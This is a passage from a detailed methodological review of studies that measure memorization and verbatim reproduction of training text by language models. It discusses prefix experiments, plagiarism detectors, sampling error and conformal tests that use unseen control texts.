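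### Human writing as a baseline

People also write sentences that already exist. To see how often, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories and explanations from Reddit and on film reviews from IMDb. All these texts were newer than the stand-in corpus and the models' training data, so the search could not match any text to itself.

The median overlap rate for human writing was zero for all three kinds of text, but it was as high as 7.5% for models. The average for human film reviews was over 7%, however, because a few reviewers had plagiarized. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80% and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

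The comparison shows that models repeat existing phrases more often than people do on similar tasks. Memorized documents may not be the reason, because models also write in a more uniform style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of text generated by many models, found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words, but not once in a comparable collection of human writing. The phrase was common in text from models trained to follow instructions and rare or absent in text from base models, which lack that training. The study suggests that the phrase spread when developers trained new models on the output of older ones.

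Such habits produce matches with web text. One of the 50-character strings that Aerni and colleagues list for GPT-4o mini is the beginning of a sentence calling a film "a testament to the power of" storytelling. Some web page used those words before March 2022, but the model could easily have written them without seeing that page.

Aerni and colleagues also asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after their training cutoffs. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which they take as evidence that memorization influences reproduction. If all the overlap for later events is accidental, about half of the overlap for earlier events is accidental too.

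However, the later events also took place after the stand-in corpus ends, so it contains no articles about them. Any article about a hurricane is likely to mention where and when it made landfall, and a search can match that phrase only if the corpus contains reports of the storm. The overlap would therefore be lower for later events even if the models had memorized nothing. A fairer test would search a corpus that covers both sets of events equally well.

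### Newer models and full training data

The models in that study are now outdated, but newer work has the advantage of searching real training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested Olmo 3 32B and two smaller models whose training data are public. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each type of prompt and counted those with an exact match of at least 50 tokens:

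| Prompt | Share of outputs with a long match |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentences similar to the training data, but not in it | 1.4% to 2.8% |

Olmo 3 copied far more with no prompt (41.4%) than when prompted with the openings of training documents (9.0% to 13.6%). Without a prompt to set the subject, a model tends to produce the kinds of document that are most common in its training data. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matched outputs from Olmo 3, and 72 were code or coding exercises. For one of the smaller models, about half were licenses and code.

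Duplicated text does not explain all the matches, since Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of that smaller model's unprompted outputs contained a match that occurred only once in the training data. The lowest figure for unprompted output, 1.9%, is low partly because of where they searched. It comes from a model trained further on Danish, which mostly wrote Danish when it had no prompt. They found long matches with its English training data in 1.9% of its outputs, and with its Danish data in 11% of the same outputs.

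Lee and colleagues also studied unprompted text, so their rates describe what GPT-2 writes when it has nothing to respond to, which may differ greatly from what it would write for a user. The Olmo 3 study used a shorter minimum match length, a lower temperature and a far larger corpus than the GPT-2 study, so the increase in verbatim matches from under 1% for GPT-2 to 41.4% for Olmo 3 doesn't measure how much memorization has grown.

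Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and did not look for paraphrases. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared the meaning of text from the SmolLM models with that of their complete training data. They divided each similarity score by the typical score for human writing that the models had not trained on, so a score of 1 means a model's text is as close to the training data as human text is. The models scored higher without a prompt than when they continued a 1,000-token passage, a setting in which the first-generation SmolLM models scored about 1. The larger SmolLM2 models were closer to their training data than the smaller ones, and training to follow instructions made the output less similar.

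One of Davydov and colleagues' examples has the same problem as the sentence about natural killer cells. When asked what happens to swallowed gum, a model answered that swallowing it is not harmful, and this answer scored 4.88. The answer is short, correct and commonplace, so a large corpus is bound to contain something close to it. Davydov and colleagues warn against using their scores to identify memorized content.

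There is less evidence on recent commercial models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Some of the real papers dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. Apart from text in the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with their originals. This is good evidence that the models did not reproduce those papers verbatim, but the check would miss paraphrases and text copied from other documents.

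### Counts from real conversations

The largest count comes from a lawsuit that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. Citing OpenAI's court brief, Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. According to the brief, the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

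This rate is tens of thousands of times lower than the 7% to 15% for chat models, but the two do not conflict. Aerni and colleagues searched a large part of the web for any string of 50 characters, whereas the lawsuit concerns particular publishers' articles. Most people who use ChatGPT also don't ask for anything like a news story. A low rate for one set of sources is weak evidence of how often the same conversations copy software licenses, song lyrics or Wikipedia.

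The two sides also dispute whether the sample is representative. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the publishers ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company failed to preserve output logs. A proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) raises the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall deleted those conversations. If many did, the remaining logs would contain too few copied articles. As of late October 2026, the court had not ruled on the publishers' claims about training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

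An exact copy of an article in a ChatGPT conversation log may not come from the model's weights, because ChatGPT can search the web and quote a page it has just opened. Studies that run a model without web access avoid this problem, but researchers who study logs of a commercial product need a record of which pages it opened.

### What a model stores but does not write

Measuring overlap with existing text in a model's ordinary output gives an estimate of how often people will encounter such text in similar use. It is a poor guide to how much text the weights contain, because the same weights can produce very different overlap rates depending on the prompt. When Aerni and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to write nothing that already existed on the internet, its average overlap rate fell from about 16% to about 6%. Even with this instruction, the models they tested occasionally reproduced passages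 of 600 to 700 characters.

A sample of generated text can easily miss rare passages. If a model writes a particular passage in one of every million documents, a sample of 10,000 documents has only a 1% chance of containing it. A service that generates a billion documents would still produce the passage about a thousand times.

Generating only one output can miss long matches that repeated sampling finds. Barmina and colleagues generated ten outputs for each everyday sentence. Fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a long match, but 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences had a long match in at least one of their ten outputs.

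## Experiments that prompt models with training prefixes

Prompting a model with the opening of a document is a more direct test of whether it has memorized that document than letting it generate freely. Zeng and colleagues ran this test on models fine-tuned for summarization, medical dialogue, question answering, translation and sentiment classification. Their study is from 2023 and its largest model has only 3 billion weights, but the study is still the most detailed use of training prefixes with a plagiarism detector.

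They calculated each rate from 10,000 prefixes, normally of 50 tokens, and checked ten candidate suffixes for each continuation.

### Rates for published models

Zeng and colleagues first tested models that other developers had fine-tuned and published:

| Task | Model | Training data | Flagged rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization | BART-Large | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 20.7% |
| Medical dialogue | BioGPT | Patients' questions to doctors | 19.6% |
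| Reading questions, free answers | T5-large | RACE | 0.3% |
| Reading questions, quoted answers | T5-large | SQuAD | 0.1% |
| Translation | FSMT | WMT19 | 0% |
| Sentiment classification | T5-base | IMDB film reviews | 0% |

Exact copies account for only 1.3 of the 20.7 percentage points for summarization and 0.1 of the 19.6 for medical dialogue. Most of the rest are paraphrase matches.

The 0% score for sentiment is weak evidence about what the model's weights store. A sentiment classifier learns to answer "Positive" or "Negative", and the detector ignores matches under 50 characters, so the model would score 0% even if it had memorized every review. Brief answers to reading questions are also too short for the detector to count.

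The matches for summarization are hard to interpret for a different reason. Zeng and colleagues print the continuations without their prompts, so readers cannot check whether the model copied facts from a prompt. One continuation describes "Tuesday's attack" on a hotel in Tripoli and cites a ministry spokesman. The detector matched it to a training text that looks back on the same attack. Both mention ten deaths and five foreign victims, one of them American. The model may have memorized these facts, but it could also have copied them from its prompt if that was the opening of another article about the attack.

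### Before and after fine-tuning

The rate for a finished model doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two models themselves, T5-base (220 million weights) and GPT-Neo (125 million), and gave each model the same prefixes before and after:

| Task | T5-base before | T5-base after | GPT-Neo before | GPT-Neo after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summarization | 13.98% | 22.33% | 25.2% | 44.3% |
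| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Sentiment classification | 0.78% | 0.80% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Reading questions | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before fine-tuning on these articles, the flagged rate for news was 14% for one model and 25% for the other. The starting rates for dialogue and film reviews were below 4%, so something about the news data must account for most of the difference.

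### Where the high starting rates come from

The news data set, Multi-News, contains a lot of repetition. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) built it from a website whose editors summarize several articles about one event. Each input joins 2 to 10 of those articles end to end and averages about 2,100 words. The 50-token prefix comes from the first article, and the suffix contains the rest of that article and at least one other report of the same event.

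Repetition between a prefix and its suffix undermines the precaution of comparing continuations only with suffixes. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, the first article opens with the arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver. The third article repeats her name, her position and the place of arrest. A model that reworded its prompt could therefore produce a paraphrase match with the suffix without having memorized anything.

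If the second article is a syndicated copy of the first, even repeating the prompt would count as a verbatim match. *An Unsupervised Masking Objective for Abstractive Multi-Document News Summarization* (2022) describes a cleaning of Multi-News that removed duplicated articles, syndicated articles and repeated photo captions, among other things, and reduced the training set from about 45,000 inputs to 42,000. One of Zeng and colleagues' verbatim examples is a dated photo caption from a Yosemite campground, the kind of text that could easily occur in both the prefix and the suffix.

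Some of the articles aren't news. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-News+*, used a language model to judge whether each article was relevant to its summary, and the model rejected 27,052 of 153,091. In a hand-checked sample of 153 articles, 17 were system messages, such as notices from the Internet Archive or Twitter's instructions for adding a location to a tweet. If first articles are typical, about one prefix in nine comes from such a message. A model trained on many web copies of such a notice could complete it from memory, but this would be memorization of boilerplate.

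Zeng and colleagues take matches before fine-tuning as a sign that the model's earlier training data included the text. This probably explains some of the matches. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that news sites were among the largest sources of C4, the web text used to train T5. C4 also contained 15.49% of the test summaries from XSum, another news data set, word for word apart from capitals and punctuation. They did not look for Multi-News, but it draws on more than 1,500 news sites, so C4 probably includes some of its articles. However, exact copies make up only 3.58 of T5-base's 13.98 points.

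Some matches are false alarms. Zeng and colleagues list a generated sentence about a 1-yard touchdown run as a paraphrase of a training sentence about a different play, a 4-yard run by the same football player. News reports of one event also resemble each other closely. When Guo and colleagues compared pairs of articles from the same Multi-News group, a simple measure of shared four-word sequences flagged 32% of them as reuse. Some of those pairs may contain real copying, and the measure is not the plagiarism detector, but the result suggests that news is an unusually difficult test.

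The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes. One check that would take little work is to run the search and the detector on the prefixes instead of the continuations. This would show how often the method flags a program that only repeats its prompt.

### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Let m₀ and m₁ be the shares of continuations that truly reproduce a source before and after fine-tuning, and φ₀ and φ₁ the false-positive rates. If recall r stays the same, the gain in the flagged rate is

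gain = r × (m₁ − m₀) + φ₁ × (1 − m₁) − φ₀ × (1 − m₀)

When the two false-positive rates are equal, this simplifies to (r − φ) × (m₁ − m₀). Subtraction then removes the constant false alarms and whatever the model could already reproduce, so the measured gain differs from the true increase only by the factor r − φ. If r = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the news gain of 8.35 points would correspond to a true increase of 13.9 points.

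But the false-positive rate, φ, may well change. T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in web text. Fine-tuning on news summaries should make it write more like a journalist, so its output may resemble more news articles whether or not it has memorized them. If neither version of the model reproduced anything, a rise in φ from 13.98% to 22.33% would produce the entire gain. A change of several points is realistic, because the false-positive rate differed by six points between two GPT models in the *PlagBench* test.

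Testing held-out text from the same data set would reveal such a change, because a model cannot memorize articles it has never seen. Zeng and colleagues did not include any in this experiment. Multi-News has 11,244 validation and test inputs, more than the experiment needed, but they report using held-out data only to check how well the models performed their tasks.

Even if a gain comes from memorization, the model may not have memorized the text from the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized in earlier training. In one experiment it describes, fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface made the model reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If T5 had already memorized a Multi-News article from C4, fine-tuning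 might only have made the article easier to extract.

### How much depends on weak paraphrase matches

Most of the gain from fine-tuning consists of low-confidence paraphrase matches:

| Type of match | News before | News after | News change | Dialogue change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim | 3.58% | 4.23% | +0.65 | −0.01 |
| Idea | 0.66% | 0.65% | −0.01 | +0.37 |
| High-confidence paraphrase | 4.28% | 6.23% | +1.95 | +1.64 |
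| Low-confidence paraphrase | 5.46% | 11.22% | +5.76 | +4.67 |
| Total | 13.98% | 22.33% | +8.35 | +6.67 |

Low-confidence matches make up half of the final rate for news and about 70% of the gain for both tasks. Without them, the news gain falls from 8.35 points to 2.59.

The paper's table on decoding methods swaps the labels on the same two news figures, giving 11.22% as the high-confidence share and 6.23% as the low-confidence share. If that table is correct, removing the low-confidence matches would leave a gain of 6.40 points. The table on prefix lengths agrees with the main results, so the mistake is probably in the decoding table, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm this.

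Zeng and colleagues do not report checking by hand how many matches in either group are correct. For dialogue, the number of verbatim matches fell from three to two in 10,000. Still, one of the verbatim examples they print is convincing because it repeats part of a patient's account of liver cirrhosis, including the misspelling "staarted", which a model is very unlikely to produce by accident. The model memorized this phrase unless the prompt also contained it.

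### Training time and model size

The best evidence that the gains include memorization comes from the number of passes through the fine-tuning data:

| Passes through the data | News | Dialogue | Sentiment | Reading questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.98% | 1.60% | 0.78% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 14.12% | 1.60% | 0.78% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 14.32% | 3.30% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 22.33% | 6.22% | 0.80% | 0.10% |
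| 10 | 22.32% | 8.27% | 0.79% | 0.15% |

The news and dialogue rates rose only after the model had seen the same texts several times, as expected if the model was memorizing them. A change of style should have appeared early, since a single pass exposes the model to 45,000 news summaries.

Oddly, the news rate jumped by eight points between the third and fifth passes and then stopped rising, and three of the four rates after one pass equal the starting rates to the hundredth of a percent. Perhaps the first pass hardly changed the model, in which case it hadn't learned the style yet either. Quality scores for the summaries at each stage would help settle this, but Zeng and colleagues give them only for the finished models.

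Zeng and colleagues also compared T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion weights. After fine-tuning, larger models had higher flagged rates for news and dialogue, but not for sentiment or reading questions. Before fine-tuning, the rates for news and dialogue changed little above 220 million weights. They conclude that larger models memorize more of the fine-tuning data. This fits earlier findings on exact copying, but the larger models also wrote summaries closer to the human ones, and better news writing may cause more false alarms. Size is also not the only influence, since GPT-Neo has little more than half as many weights as T5-base but had twice its flagged rate for news.

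### Decoding and prefix length

All the rates for T5-base so far come from greedy decoding. Sampling lowered the rates for the fine-tuned news and dialogue models considerably:

| Decoding method | News, total | News, verbatim only | Dialogue | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 22.33% | 4.23% | 8.27% | 0.80% |
| Top-p (p = 0.8) | 13.57% | 4.07% | 7.26% | 1.08% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 10.80% | 2.54% | 5.76% | 1.02% |
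| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 5.82% | 1.28% | 3.72% | 0.89% |

With plain sampling, the fine-tuned news model had less than half the flagged rate of the un-fine-tuned T5-base with greedy decoding. For news, the decoding method therefore made more difference than fine-tuning.

Top-p sampling nearly halved the paraphrase matches for news, from 17.45% to 8.96%, but left the verbatim matches almost unchanged. This suggests that the model gave the copied passages high probability at every step, whether it was copying from memory or from the prompt. Many of the paraphrase matches must have depended on the particular sentences that greedy decoding produced.

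Longer prefixes raised the total for news, but the verbatim share moved unevenly:

| Prefix length | Total | Verbatim | High-confidence paraphrase | Low-confidence paraphrase | Idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 12.25% | 1.74% | 0.88% | 6.78% | 2.85% |
| 30 tokens | 20.68% | 7.07% | 3.05% | 9.15% | 1.41% |
| 50 tokens | 22.33% | 4.23% | 6.23% | 11.22% | 0.65% |
| 100 tokens | 29.66% | 10.61% | 4.27% | 13.99% | 0.79% |

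The drop in the verbatim rate from 7.07% to 4.23% amounts to 284 continuations, far too many to come from chance variation among prefixes. The drop may arise partly because each case gets only one label. High-confidence paraphrases rose by 3.18 points over the same interval, and the combined rate for the two types increases steadily, from 2.62% to 10.12%, 10.46% and 14.88%. If the detector shifted borderline cases from verbatim to paraphrase, the verbatim rate alone is a poor guide to the effect of context. Separate training runs or changes in the detector's settings could also cause such a drop.

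More context helps a model recall a text, as Carlini and colleagues showed with exact matches. In Multi-News, however, a longer prefix also contains more facts that may recur in the suffix, and the model can copy them. Zeng and colleagues publish no starting rates for the other prefix lengths, so we can't subtract this effect.

For dialogue, the rate rose only from 6.28% with 10 tokens to 8.27% with 50, and it showed no consistent increase for sentiment or reading questions. Predictable text could explain why longer prefixes had so little effect. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that longer prefixes uncovered many more memorized 50-token suffixes but helped less with four-token names. It attributes the smaller gain to names like "United States of America", which a model can produce without a specific prompt.

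### Sampling error and systematic error

Zeng and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate intervals for their rates. They drew 10,000 verdicts at random, with replacement, from the original 10,000 and recalculated the rate, repeating this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the rate would vary with a different random selection of prefixes.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. At a rate of 22.33%, the standard error is √(0.2233 × 0.7767 / 10,000) = 0.42 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 21.5% to 23.1%. The paper reports three intervals for this rate. Two, 21.52% to 23.14% and 21.48% to 23.18%, agree with the formula, but the third, 21.99% to 22.67%, is less than half as wide. The interval for T5-base on reading questions before fine-tuning is also implausibly narrow. The detector flagged 8 continuations, and the interval runs from 7 to 9,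 whereas chance alone would allow roughly 3 to 16.

Even a correct bootstrap interval doesn't account for detector errors, because every resampled case keeps its original label. If half of the 2,233 flagged continuations were false positives, about half of the flagged continuations in each resample would be too. The interval would still center on 22.33%, although the true share of the sample would be close to 11% if the method had missed nothing. Testing a million prefixes would make the interval ten times narrower but leave it centered on the same wrong value.

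The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, since they describe one finished model. They assume the cases are independent, which can fail when several continuations share a prompt. Barmina and colleagues generated about ten continuations for each of roughly 1,000 training prefixes. Olmo 3 reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 1.28% of the continuations, with a 95% interval from 0.67% to 1.98%. This interval is about three times as wide as it would be if the continuations were independent.

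### Why the tasks differ

Zeng and colleagues argue that a language model memorizes more when its task requires more of the input. A few words can show whether a film review is positive, while a summary depends on the whole article. They express this in a simplified linear model, where a text is a grid of D tokens by d numbers, generated from a smaller grid of K by k hidden features. A classifier has to learn d + D numbers, and a summarizer has to learn dk + DK. With d = 768, D = 512 and k = K = 100, the classifier learns 1,280 numbers and the summarizer learns 128,000.

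These numbers describe a general way of turning texts into summaries, though, and are the same for every text, so learning them is different from storing a particular article. The argument's method of reconstructing an input also requires its summary, which someone with only the prefix doesn't have.

Their second piece of evidence is attention, the weights a model gives to different input tokens as it generates text. Attention spread widely across the input for summarization and dialogue, but concentrated on a few tokens for sentiment and reading comprehension questions. T5-base showed the same patterns before fine-tuning, so they reflect how a model processes its input for a given task, not how much of the training data it retains.

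Zeng and colleagues ran a more persuasive, controlled experiment. They fine-tuned T5-base on one set of clothing reviews, once to summarize them and once to classify them as positive or negative. The summarization model had the higher flagged rate, so differences between data sets can't be the whole explanation. But the training outputs still differed in length, and a model trained to give one-word answers has less opportunity to produce a match. The summaries also share content with the reviews, so a model that memorized a summary could appear to have memorized the review. Comparing continuations of equal length would remove the length problem.

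### Later studies

No published study appears to have run this detector on a model from 2025 or 2026 prompted with its training prefixes. The closest follow-up, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025), used Lee and colleagues' code and default settings on the four sizes of GPT-2. Wang and Li fine-tuned the models on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2's original training could not have included. They also repeated papers while keeping the total number of training samples fixed, so training on 20 copies of each paper left room for only one twentieth as many different papers.

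When they updated all of the smallest model's weights, paraphrase matches exceeded 50% at 20 copies. This is strong evidence of memorization, because the training data contained fewer different papers and should therefore have produced fewer chance matches. They also tried LoRA, which uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the detector found almost no matches at any model size or number of copies.

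Models fine-tuned with LoRA may memorize training text despite the near-zero rates Wang and Li found. Wang and Li generated their 1,000 samples per model without training prefixes, and a prefix can bring out text that free generation misses. Savine used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short medical texts, with one text repeated 16 times. When prompted with the first half of that text at a temperature of 0.1, the model completed the second half exactly. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, it matched only six tokens in a row.

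Wang and Li also fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but scored them with embeddings instead of the detector. Most other recent work relies on exact or nearly exact matches:

- *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measures the share of suffixes that a model reproduces exactly after each pass through the fine-tuning data.
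- *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compares models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, before and after fine-tuning on medical benchmarks. It found no substantial increase in exact memorization.
- *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses the model's state before fine-tuning to predict which sequences it will memorize. Removing those sequences from the data substantially reduced memorization.

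*Hubble* (2025) tests memorization of paraphrases by comparing probabilities. Its models were trained on one of two rewordings of a sentence, and the test checks whether they assign that version the higher probability. They began to do so after as few as four copies in the training data. This detects memorization of a specific wording without a search or a plagiarism detector, but it doesn't measure how often a model would generate a paraphrase of its own.

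## Comparisons with text the model has never seen

Generating a training text is evidence of memorization only if the model is less likely to generate comparable control text that it never trained on. The model can't have memorized the control text, so if it generates that text anyway, the cause must be something else, such as predictable wording or help from the prompt. The same cause could explain its success with training text. Cooper and colleagues build a statistical test on this comparison between training and control text, which they call a matched comparison.

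In one experiment, the chat version of Olmo 2 32B received prompts to repeat a passage word for word. The passages were the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data and of 3,000 newer articles. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the unseen ones. On its own, the first figure would look like extensive memorization, but the similar result on unseen passages shows that the model was copying from its prompt.

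One published method of measuring memorization can succeed on text the model has never seen. It searches for a prompt, usually a string of nonsense, that makes a model generate a target sentence, and it counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B likely to generate a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, though that prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but success with this method doesn't show that it did.

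Experiments with training prefixes have a milder form of the same problem. With Zeng and colleagues' news data, a model can produce matches by rewording its prompt, and it could do the same with articles it had never seen.

### How the conformal test works

To decide how much more readily a model must generate a training text, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which takes its cutoff from the controls. Every text gets a score for how easily the model generates it. The usual score is the probability of the exact suffix given the prefix, which the experimenter can calculate without generating anything. The test has three steps:

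1. Choose a false-positive rate α, then score N control texts.
2. Multiply α by N + 1 and round down to get K. The Kth-highest control score is the cutoff.
3. Score the training text in the same way, and call it memorized only if its score is above the cutoff.

An equivalent rule uses a p-value, the share of all N + 1 texts that score at least as high as the training text s, counting s itself:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

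The experimenter calls s memorized if p(s) is at most α. With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the fifth-highest control score is the cutoff. Suppose the five highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02:

| Score of the training text | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1% | memorized |
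| 0.06 | 3 | 4% | memorized |
| 0.03 | 4 | 5% | memorized |
| 0.02 | 5 | 6% | no claim |

If the model did not train on s, then s and the 99 controls are 100 unseen texts of the same kind, and s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It passes only if it ranks in the top five, so the false positive rate is 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed, and ties can only lower the rate.

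The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With N controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (N + 1), so 99 controls can't support a false-positive rate below 1%, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The 5% false-positive rate is also an average over the sets of controls an experimenter might draw. If the 99 controls include few predictable texts, the cutoff will be too low. For 95% of possible draws, the cutoff's actual false-positive rate lies between about 1.7% and 10%. For the 5,000 controls and 0.1% target that Cooper and colleagues use, the range is 0.03% to 0.20%. The rate applies to each text separately, so testing 1,000 unseen texts at 5% would produce about 50 false claims.

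The test controls false positives but doesn't estimate how much memorization it misses, since a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce a text that scored below the cutoff.

The test also handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. If the score is 1 for an exact repetition and 0 otherwise, about 70% of the controls score 1, so the cutoff is 1. No training text can score higher, so the experimenter doesn't claim memorization.

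### What makes a control comparable

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the model had never seen the text under test, every ordering of that text's score and the N control scores would be equally likely. Experimenters therefore need to choose the controls by the same rule as the training texts, match their source, format and length, and use the same model, prompts and decoding method for both.

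If the controls are harder to predict than the training texts, the cutoff will be too low. Suppose half of a newspaper's training texts are weather reports and half are feature articles, but all the controls are features. If 5% of unseen features exceed the cutoff, 20% of unseen weather reports might exceed it. The test would then have a false-positive rate of 12.5% for this mixture, not the intended 5%.

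Control texts that the model has seen score high and raise the test's threshold, so the test misses memorized texts but makes no extra false claims. Choosing text from after the training cutoff doesn't fully prevent this, because new pages often contain old text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found five newer Wikipedia passages that Olmo 2 models could reproduce, and traced all five to older wording. One passage, from a 2025 page about a Philippine provincial board, describes how voters elect such a board. About 80 similar pages, most from 2020, contain the same description. Hidden duplicates like these also complicate the dispute over whether models can complete text absent from their training data.

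A random split made before training is the best source of controls. If developers set aside one document in twenty at random, the two groups differ only by chance, although duplicates can end up in both. Researchers studying a finished model usually have to use newer text, which may differ from the training text in subject as well as date.

### Wikipedia passages

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to Olmo 2 32B. They took 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023 and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each article and used greedy decoding to see whether it reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly:

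| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | Control floor | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

The control floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee. With greedy decoding, it equals the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by N + 1. For 10-token suffixes the floor is 1.84%, about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training passages. Without controls, the full 7.54% would have been attributed to memorization, although predictability alone could account for 1.84 points of it. The floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single reproduced control, which turned out to contain older text.

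Cooper and colleagues call the difference the calibrated memorization rate:

calibrated rate = share of training texts above the cutoff − share of unseen texts above the cutoff

This rate is lower than m, the true share of memorized texts, because it equals m multiplied by r − φ. The gain from fine-tuning is reduced by a factor of the same form, but here r is the unknown share of memorized texts that score above the cutoff.

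The two rows of the table have very different false-positive rates, so they don't show that 10-token suffixes reveal more memorization. To compare the lengths fairly, Cooper and colleagues scored each suffix by its probability under top-k sampling and set both false-positive rates to 0.1%. Many unseen 10-token endings are easy to predict, so a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed one above only 0.0000089. The calibrated rate was 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50.

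The 50-token result is sensitive to a few bad controls. A manual check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the strictest the controls allow.

Calibration also helps compare models of different sizes. Larger models predict unseen text better, which may explain part of the increase with size that Zeng and colleagues found. Cooper and colleagues set each Olmo 2 model's cutoff from its own control scores, so models that predicted unseen text better got a higher cutoff. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate still rose from 7.62% for the 7B model to 9.08% for 13B and 11.38% for 32B. At 0.1%, the two larger models tied at 3.7%.

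The comparison could exaggerate memorization because the two groups of articles cover different events. An article from 2022 may describe an election or a football season that many other training texts also covered, while the results of events in 2024 aren't in the training data. The model could therefore complete a short training passage using what other texts said about the event, without having memorized that article. This could account for part of the 5.70-point difference for 10-token suffixes, but it is a much less plausible explanation for 50 tokens of exact wording.

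### Whole books

The same logic can show how much of a particular book a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) slide a 100-token window through a book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They use the first half of each window as the prefix and calculate the probability that the model continues with the second half. They count the second half as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens means a geometric mean of at least about 87% per token.

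The 2026 study replaced this fixed threshold with one taken from a matched book. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They looked for quotations of older text among the highest-scoring passages of each newer book and removed them. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then took the highest remaining score, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used it as the cutoff for the older book:

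| Book in the training data | Unseen book by the same author | Cutoff | Share of the book above the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

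These cutoffs are less extreme than they look, because a 50-token suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have a typical probability of 38% each. No 50-token passage of the author's new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was that predictable.

*Killer Instinct* was in the training data and is almost two decades older than its control, yet only one of its windows scored above the cutoff. The high scores of the other three books therefore can't be a general effect of comparing old books with new ones.

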